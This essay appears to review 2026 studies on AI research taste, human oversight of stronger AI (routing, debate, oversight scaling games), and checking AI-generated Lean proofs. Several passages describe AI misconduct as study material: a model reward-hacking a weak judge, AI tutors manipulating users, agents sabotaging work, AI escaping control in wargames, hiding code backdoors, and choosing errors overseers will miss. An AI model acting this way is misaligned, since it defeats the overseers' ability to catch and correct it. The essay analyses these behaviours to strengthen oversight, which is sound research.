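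Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance on deception and people closed 20%, which makes the difference look larger. The 20% appears to be an average over all six human ideas for fixing that fault, and the best of them closed at least half the gap.

Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs, each from one of the human ideas, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to try it first but could later abandon it. Both groups did about equally well, so a person's suggestion at the start had no detectable benefit on these problems. The comparison nearly matches the definition of adding value, because both groups had the same agents, problems and computing budget.

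People might still help by stepping in later. Jon Edwards improved his correspondence games by sending the engine back to a line it had dismissed, but the researchers in this study had no chance to do this. Both groups of agents had also read a survey of the published literature, so all of them could draw on many earlier human ideas.

### Judging a proposal

An agent that can test 150 ideas doesn't need to be good at predicting which will work, but judgment matters more when each idea takes months to test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

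Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so the researchers were choosing only among AI-written ideas. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, spending about six minutes on each, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart, and they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

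Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that person, agreed with the answer an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%.

Even the 60% score may be due in large part to luck. On 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real skill. But the other 18 models all scored within the range expected from guessing.

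The human figure depends on how Baig and colleagues chose the pairs. Before discussion or filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments but the models could not. One reply accepted this but argued that giving a model more time to reason is a fairer equivalent.

A larger problem is that the benchmark treats agreement with an expert as the correct answer. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. Suppose each expert picks the better proposal 87% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts would then agree about 77% of the time, which matches the observed rate. A perfect judge would score only 87% on the benchmark, and a model scoring 60% would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time. On these assumptions,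 the models are worse than the experts.

But experts' mistakes may not be independent. All ten came from two organizations in the same small field, and they may favor the same fashionable ideas. If so, they could agree 77% of the time while being little better than chance at picking good research, and even a model with excellent judgment would score close to 50%. TASTE shows that models are poor substitutes for these experts' opinions, but it doesn't measure how good those opinions are.

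Models may also improve if they learn from a large record of past judgments. Gong and colleagues found that eleven leading models barely beat chance when judging research pitches in management. Language models trained on journals' publication decisions judged better than both the leading models and human experts. But the standard was still the journals' opinion, so a model trained this way could learn their prejudices along with their good sense.

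### Choosing the goal

Chen and colleagues' agents looked for ways to reduce deception because people had decided that deception was worth reducing and had built benchmarks for it. An experiment can show which method reduces deception most, but not whether deception matters more than violations of privacy, because that depends on what people value. Similarly, a mathematical proof can't establish that its theorem was worth proving. On this argument, people will still have to choose the goals of research, however capable AI becomes.

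One reply is that research goals can depend on human values even if no person chooses the goals. Someone who knows a friend well can pick a restaurant the friend will like. Similarly, an AI system that could predict which research people would support after careful thought could pick the research for them. People would still have the authority to reject its choice, but if they always agreed with it, their judgment would add nothing to the result.

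TASTE is a small test of this reply, because the models had to predict what people would prefer. They did badly, partly for a reason that seems fixable. The researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models were given the same instructions but focused on this anyway. Hiding the question from them raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs.

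According to Baig and colleagues, 23% of disagreements in the researchers' discussions came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work more widely. Experiments could settle many of these. Another 21% came from differences in how researchers weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success. Even perfect predictions of everyone's preferences would not settle whose to follow. People's goals also change as they learn what is possible, so following predictions based on their past choices could mean pursuing goals they would have dropped.

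People also have to turn a goal into something a program can pursue. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact in which agents often misunderstood the spirit of their task, a mistake that only someone who knows the purpose of the score can notice.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that AI models' main weakness was in turning research directions into the concrete approaches that researchers went on to pursue, rather than in finding the directions themselves. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people's advantage lay in seeing the big picture. They gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four areas of AI and computing, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared them with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. However, this comparison tests whether models can match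 what a field does next, not whether they know what it should do, so a proposal better than anything published in 2026 would count as a miss.

### Is feedback the difference?

AI did best where it could try something, see a score and try again:

| Test | What AI had to choose | Feedback during the task | Standard for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | experiments | a score after each experiment | measured performance | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
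| Chen and colleagues | training methods | a score after about 30 minutes of training | measured performance | beat the best human idea on all seven faults |
| TASTE | the better of two proposals | none | an expert's preference | 60%, against 77% for experts |
| IdeaTaste | research proposals | none | papers published the next year | well short of human researchers |

Fast feedback lets a program make up for poor guesses by testing more of them, and it provides training data. Jaffe and Sherburn tested its importance more directly by hiding the scoring method on four of their problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts in the comparison could see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with an expert who couldn't.

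The tests in the table also differ in how they define success. Success meant a measured result in the tests AI won, but agreeing with people or doing what they did next in the tests people won. The second standard gives people a built-in advantage, so their lead could come from the lack of feedback, the choice of standard, or both.

Slow feedback is bad for human judgment too. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, researchers who seldom learn whether a rejected proposal would have worked have little chance to develop reliable intuition about proposals. The 53% agreement between researchers before discussion is what one would expect if their intuition were unreliable. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated safety research could mislead people even if the AI does not intend to deceive them. That danger is greatest where the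 only check is a person's unreliable judgment.

A fair test of research taste would ask experts and AI to rank the same untried proposals, then carry out all of them, including the ones everyone disliked. Jaffe and Sherburn did part of this with 1,173 experiments, asking models to predict each score from a description of the experiment and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. They did not test people, so it is still unknown whether experts would have predicted the results better.

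## What does this imply for overseeing AI more capable than its overseers?

People who oversee an AI system more capable than themselves are in much the same position as a chess player using an engine stronger than they are. They can't expect to beat the system at the task, so they are useful mainly if they catch some of its mistakes. Having a second AI check the first instead would be cheaper and, on many tasks, more accurate, but AI systems often make the same mistakes as one another.

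*SLMJury* (2026), which tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct, shows how little an extra AI can add. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best panel of three 89.61%, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues had found a similar pattern in image-recognition networks, whose errors were more like one another's than like people's.

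A system in training can also learn to exploit its judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. As training went on, the judge accepted more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. A model could learn to exploit a human judge too, but probably through different mistakes. Jain and colleagues argue that a team of people and AI may therefore be harder to exploit than either alone. They add that an advanced AI judge might sabotage its own ratings. People can also sabotage theirs, but institutions have long experience guarding against that.

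### Improving an answer and rejecting one

An overseer can be useful without improving any answers. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who could not have answered any of the questions rejects 20 of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 20 of the right ones. People now act on 30 wrong answers instead of 50, but the number of right answers also falls from 950 to 930, so the reviewer has made things worse by the standard that works for chess. The reviewer is still well worth having if a wrong answer could put a dangerous drug on sale and a rejected answer only causes a delay.

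Most oversight experiments measure accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally and can miss this benefit. But they do show whether people's errors differ from an AI's, and whether anyone can tell in advance when to listen to people.

### Fact-checking with a stronger AI

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment is close to real oversight, because the task was to judge another AI's work. People and an AI rater judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI rater searched the web and assessed each sentence 50 times. Its answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

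People did better than the AI where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. These sentences were about 15% of the total, so using the people's answers for them raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off after seeing the results, which probably overstates the gain a little, though a range of other cut-offs also worked.

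They then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Each group of participants saw different parts of the AI's work:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than with no help |

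Only the search results with quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy overall. Finding sources is tedious, and a program can do it quickly. The evidence gives people more information but leaves the judgment to them. A verdict also gives them a conclusion, and on these sentences it was wrong about 40% of the time. In the averaging formula, seeing the verdict makes people's errors more correlated with the AI's, which reduces the benefit of consulting them.

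When people with this evidence handled the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that improvement, because people from earlier rounds could return. By a later round, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and routing the low-confidence sentences to these practised people gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%. By then the evidence made no detectable difference, and showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An organization that tests its reviewers' tools only once could therefore end up with tools that make its reviewers less accurate.

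### A gain of 0.4 points

Routing worked for fact-checking partly because the AI rater's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether routing would work more widely. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including reading comprehension, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, factual questions and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times, and more than 420 people supplied the human answers.

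The researchers dropped one source from the routing test because the model was almost perfect on it. They used part of the remaining data to tune the routing rules and tested them on the other 952 items:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.9% |
| Best routing rule | 69.3% |
| Perfect routing | about 77.8% |

The last figure follows because people were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items. Someone who always knew whose answer to use could have gained those 8.9 points. The best rule gained 0.4 points, a net four items out of a possible 85 or so, and missed more than 95% of the available improvement.

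Some of that improvement was unattainable. A person who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so the 8.9% must include lucky guesses that no rule could have predicted. But the routing signal was also poor: on the deception transcripts, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. People came closer to the model's accuracy on these transcripts than on most other tasks, so the signal failed where they had a relatively good chance of helping.

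In one set of transcripts, called Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor may be secretly trying to get a user to do something unsafe. People were right 83.3% of the time and the model 81.7%. People tended to notice social manipulation, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model tended to detect technical threats, such as suspicious links. Routing transcripts to people or the model by type of threat might therefore work better than routing them by confidence. However, the model was wrong on only 15 of the 100 transcripts, so the pattern needs testing on new ones.

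Xu and colleagues also see a great opportunity in SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent may be carrying out sabotage alongside its assigned work. People and the model disagreed on 60% of these, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two people flipping coins would disagree half the time. People were right on 42.2% of the transcripts and the model on 57.8%. Sabotage succeeded in about two-thirds of them, so someone who called every transcript suspicious would have been right more often than either. The low accuracy may be partly due to the labels, because the researchers counted a transcript as innocent if the sabotage did not succeed, which could include failed attempts that a careful reader would rightly find suspicious.

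Xu and colleagues then tried to help people with the items on which the model was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their average accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on items that the model had already answered correctly:

| | Items | People without help | People shown two answers |
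|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The increase in the second row could be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a real benefit of up to about 13 points. The increase in the first row is statistically significant but of little use to an overseer, because the team could have used the model's answer in those cases anyway. The help mostly made people agree with the model more often. Participants adopted one of the suggestions 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

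Overseers who let an AI break up their work also let it decide which questions they will consider. This caused problems with a second kind of help, in which the model divided each item into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to people. The team got all 17 deception transcripts in this test wrong. In one of them, a tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model came up with ten questions about things like weeds and keeping cats away, but none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

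The participants in this study were crowd workers, and experts might catch many more errors in subjects they know. GPT-5-mini is also far from the strongest model available, and a stronger one would leave fewer errors to catch. Because these differences would have opposite effects, it is hard to say what experts working with a leading model would achieve. Participants could also consult other AI tools, so some of their mistakes may have come from those tools. A study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points, so the true gain from routing could easily be zero.

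### Two AIs arguing before a weaker judge

If people struggle to find an AI's mistakes, another AI could point them out. In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI, picks the winner. Each system has every reason to find the flaws in its opponent's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

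*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts mixed early results. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In 2024 Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters under the same arrangement, but Kenton's group found that when nothing was hidden from the judges, debate had no consistent advantage over judges answering directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters supplying useful passages rather than from judges evaluating arguments better.

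Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and hid no text from them. The questions covered ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. For people who heard from a single adviser instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

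The improvement after debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would have produced more than half of the gain. The percentages imply about 90 judges, too few for the final score of 57.6% to be reliably better than guessing. More encouragingly, confident judges were more accurate. In a larger group that included people from another of the experiments, 61.3% were right after the debate, compared with 75% of the most confident quarter or so. An overseer could use that difference to decide which verdicts to accept.

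AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. When it combined different models, they gave up wrong answers more often, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58% to 64%. So a mixture of AI systems can provide some of the variety that makes people useful as overseers.

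Style can sway a human judge whichever side is right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim that framed the case. The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But a system that learns by winning debates would also keep the rhetoric that sways its judges.

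Kenton and colleagues saw this happen when they added a critic to their training on mathematics problems. At first the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which the AI judge tended to favour. Once the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than it had without a critic. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that the word limit sometimes leaves a critic too little space to explain a subtle error.

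Debate, when it helps, mainly helps judges reject wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of stronger and weaker AI models on programming and logic problems. In three of the pairs, adding a critic reduced how often the judge accepted a wrong answer by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making it reject many more right ones. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat its claims without checking them. Further rounds of debate made no measurable difference. If people behave similarly, overseers may need only one good criticism that they can check, such as an input that makes a program fail.

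### As the skill gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight will hold up as AI systems improve. They treat it as a game between an overseer and a system that is trying to get past it, and measure skill with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseer's rating at the game is E_G and the other system's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

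P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A player with an Elo rating 400 points below an opponent's wins about one game in 11. But a model's rating at a particular game can rise faster or slower than its general ability. Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games, both as the overseer and as the AI being overseen, and estimated how quickly each rating rises with general ability.

They also considered oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Each stage is easier than a single large jump, but every stage has to succeed. Four stages that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 66% of the time. With the best number of stages, their estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability are:

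| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the secret killer in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than no oversight, even though it makes debate look by far the safest method, because a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time. The rates fall further as the capability gap between the AI and its overseer widens.

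In the games Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better at getting past one. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked, but no better at hiding them. These results suggest that people designing oversight could favor checks where greater ability helps the overseer more than the model trying to evade them.

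The percentages themselves deserve little trust. Engels and colleagues fitted straight lines to the ratings and assumed the lines would continue, and the models deceived only because the researchers told them to. All the players were AI systems, so the estimates don't directly measure how well people would oversee AI. The widening gap is a more serious problem for people than for a chain of AI overseers, because a human overseer's ability won't rise along with the models'.

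### Where games stop being a good guide

The histories of chess, Go and protein folding support some optimism about finding faults. Pelrine beat KataGo with a method that an attacking program had found, and Foldit players exposed an error in Rosetta. The game's result showed that Pelrine's method worked, and laboratory tests helped confirm the Rosetta error, so neither success depended on trusting someone's feeling that the program was wrong. These cases are good evidence for giving overseers independent tests and programs that attack the system, and weaker evidence for relying on their unaided intuition.

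The same histories suggest that choosing between a person's answer and a machine's becomes harder as the machine improves. In both the chess experiment with Maia and Leela and Xu and colleagues' study, the weaker partner could still have helped, but no practical method could reliably identify when it would.

But a chess engine does not try to mislead its partner, so its mistakes fall wherever its search or training left gaps, whether or not the partner is likely to notice them. A deceptive AI system could choose the mistakes its overseer is likely to miss. A reviewer who catches half of an honest system's errors might catch almost none of a deceptive system's, and no one could predict that drop from their record with the honest system. The overseer would be in KataGo's position in the Go case, and the AI in the attacker's. KataGo's blind spot survived several attempts to repair it, and people's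 blind spots may be just as persistent.

Unlike an engine, a language model can also argue for its answer, and language models now argue more persuasively than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, researched them in advance and earned bonuses for persuading people. They moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points on average, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. After about eight further hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still about four points behind.

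The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI can deliver. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did as well as the coached debaters. Limiting how much an AI can say to its overseers, as Kenton and colleagues did with their critic, should therefore reduce its influence, but the overseers would still face something as persuasive as a champion debater.

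These conversations were about policy, where there is often no correct answer, and the people in them were not trained to look for errors. An auditor can check claims and take time to decide. The AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller with people who already knew more about the issue. So the results don't show that an AI could talk an auditor into approving dangerous work, but they make it unwise to assume that expertise in argument would protect the auditor.

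Showing overseers evidence instead of verdicts may not protect them either. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the quotations came word for word from real websites, and the AI that selected them was trying to be accurate. A deceptive AI could select equally genuine quotations that support the wrong conclusion. Overseers who see only those quotations might judge them well and still be misled. They therefore need a way to find evidence that the AI did not select.

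## How can people check scientific results they could not have produced?

People can often check an answer that they could never have found. A standard example is the logic problem 3-SAT, which consists of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each. A solution sets the switches so that every rule has at least one of its three in the named position. With 300 switches there are more settings than atoms in the observable universe, but anyone can check a single setting against the rules in minutes.

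If no setting works, there may be no comparably short proof to check. Inria's *large proofs* discusses a negative answer whose computer-generated proof was about as big as all of Wikipedia.

Scientific results also vary in how hard they are to check. This is a rough ranking, with the cheapest first:

| Result | What a person has to check | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit counterexample | that the calculation comes out as claimed | minutes |
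| A formal proof of a statement in standard terms | that the statement has its intended meaning | hours or days |
| A molecule designed to fold or bind | that it does so in a laboratory | weeks or months |
| A formal proof that needs new definitions | that the definitions match what specialists mean | a month or more |
| A long proof in ordinary language | every step | months or years |
| A treatment meant to help patients | whether treated patients do better than others | years |

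As Schneier (2026) points out in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, the hard part of the Jacobian counterexample was finding it, so it belongs in the top row. A result can also move up the table. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a computer verified it in November 2026, after AI systems had become good at translating ordinary proofs into formal ones.

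### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean has a core program, called the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. People can therefore know that the steps of the Riemann proof are valid without reading its 17 million lines, but someone still has to read the final theorem and the definitions it depends on, which are usually a tiny part of the code.

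Someone also has to make sure that the kernel really checked the whole proof. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be written to fool the checker. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. It describes four levels of checking:

1. The editor shows a double check mark when the kernel accepts a proof. The mark can appear even if an earlier result that the proof uses has a gap, which authors fill with the placeholder "sorry".
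2. A command lists every axiom behind the theorem. There should be at most three, all standard. Anything else is a gap or an extra assumption. Someone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can "prove" it in one line.
3. A separate tool runs the stored proof through the kernel again, which catches some tricks for adding a theorem without checking it.
4. For the riskiest cases, a person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. A program called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

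Comparator can also use a second kernel, according to Lean's page on the tool, so a false proof would have to get past both. The remaining risks are a bug in the software and a mistake in the trusted statement. The mistake is probably the bigger risk, because thousands of projects use the same kernel and could expose a bug, while only a few people may ever read a particular statement closely.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

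In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here are two attempts to state this in Lean, where ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exist", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then":

```
∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, (p.Prime ∧ q.Prime) ∧ p + q = n
∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, (p.Prime ∧ q.Prime) → p + q = n
```

The lines differ only in their last logical symbol. With ∧, the statement is Goldbach's conjecture. With →, it means that we can choose p and q so that, if both are prime, they add up to n. We can choose 4 for both. Since 4 is not prime, the condition is false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The same choice works for every n, so a student could prove the statement in one line. Lean would accept the proof, and the list of axioms would look normal.

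One way to catch this mistake is to try using the theorem. Goldbach's conjecture immediately gives two primes that add up to 100, while the version with → does not. A very short proof of a famous problem should also make people suspicious.

Mistakes like this are common. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026) describes an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems. The audit produced 4,833 findings, including statements with counterexamples, theorems with no real content and unsound axioms, and all of them had passed the machine's checks.

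The same article reports a dispute over OpenAI's counterexample to the Connes rigidity conjecture, which concerns when two different groups (algebraic descriptions of symmetry) can produce the same larger structure. For the counterexample to work, both of its groups must meet certain technical conditions. A day after OpenAI announced it, J. L. Nielsen traced the definitions through 37,000 lines of Lean and argued that one of the groups did not meet the conditions. Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean. They may be wrong, but running Lean again cannot settle the dispute. Both sides could have valid proofs about slightly different objects, so someone has to compare the definitions.

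### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that 3-SAT has no real shortcut. According to their Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables (the switches). On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that refutes this. Leaving aside a much smaller factor, its running time is at most

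2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps. Lance Fortnow gives this bound in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) and notes that the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker one. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that log log n is squared in the Lean version. Either bound refutes the hypothesis.

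Neither bound implies that a useful program exists. Suppose the constant hidden in the big-O notation is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. The exponent in the paper falls to n/2 only when there are 2^256 variables, or about 10^77. At that size, the exponent in the Lean version is still 4n, which is far worse than trying every setting. That exponent drops below n only beyond about 2^65,536 variables. The theorem is correct, but a company that heard a computer had verified a faster way to solve 3-SAT would be wrong to expect better scheduling software from it.

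A formal theorem can match what mathematicians meant and still not answer what anyone else wanted to know. The computer scientist Ben Recht thinks complexity theory has had this problem from the start. In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) goes back to 1965, when Jack Edmonds wanted to call an algorithm "efficient" but had no exact definition of the word. Recht argues that researchers went on to solve puzzles created by their own definitions and forgot the practical question behind them.

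OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the outside review. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis and were well placed to judge whether the Lean statement matched it. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that the reviewers were unpaid and signed no confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release. They also plan a fully readable proof, an online review meeting by the end of 2026, and an in-person meeting in 2027.

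Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that were simpler but had weaker bounds. It is unclear whether either used AI. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof. They said the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT was "invaluable" for exploring definitions and approaches (quoted in Cook 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). So people probably did much of the simplifying, with help from the same kind of system that had produced the original proof.

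Experts also worked out what the refutation does not imply. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. Those arguments no longer work, but the problems may still be hard. Fortnow explains that the new algorithm gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Clément Canonne, of the University of Sydney, said of the collapse of this network of results, "We have no idea why yet" (Science Official, *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption*, 2026).

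Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on Hexagon, an online repository that shows how much of each paper people understand. The paper is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". Such a label takes little effort to add and gives readers information that a Lean certificate doesn't, though its accuracy depends on the contributor's honesty.

### Yang–Mills and a theorem that was too weak

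Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades without a proof that its equations define a consistent theory in four dimensions. To solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, someone must prove this and also show that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

People checking a Lean proof need to confirm that its definitions match the names given to them. In *New Member*, a post on the Lean forum, Washburn (2025) announced a 9,250-line proof of both parts of the Yang–Mills existence and mass gap problem, with no gaps or added axioms. The proof started from a framework Washburn had developed, and its final theorem asserts that some object meets a condition named "is_pure_su3_ym". Whether that object is a Yang–Mills theory depends on how the condition is defined. The mass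 gap was still an open problem in November 2026.

OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part of the prize problem, and gave its proof to five experts before publishing it. The group is chaired by David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, and includes Arthur Jaffe, who helped write the problem's official description. They accepted the result in November, but the review found two faults. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills, because other theories could also have the properties it proved. The committee devised stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

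So the mathematics was better than the accompanying evidence showed. A different construction might have satisfied the weak theorem but failed the stronger tests, and Lean would have accepted it too. The experts worked out what else should be true if the statement meant what people thought, and then checked whether it was. The same method exposes the faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. A proof checker cannot detect missing credit, so someone has to know the earlier papers well enough to recognize them in an unfamiliar form.

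The review was controversial because the committee kept the proof private while checking it. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) describes pressure from mathematicians to publish, and reports that 1,147 pages of the proof would have to wait until after the Lean version. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues had said they were checking that the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Later they argued that a short delay lets readers see a result with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But they decided that a group should not set such a policy for itself, and on 25 November they released everything they had left, marked as unassessed.

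Secrecy makes checking less thorough even if the reviewers are excellent, because five people will miss some things that a few hundred motivated readers would find. Nielsen could object to the Connes result within a day because OpenAI had published the code.

### What the lattice results meant for encryption

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results on lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. This kind of encryption relies on hard problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and cryptographers designed it to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The proof-checking program Lean had checked the proofs, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

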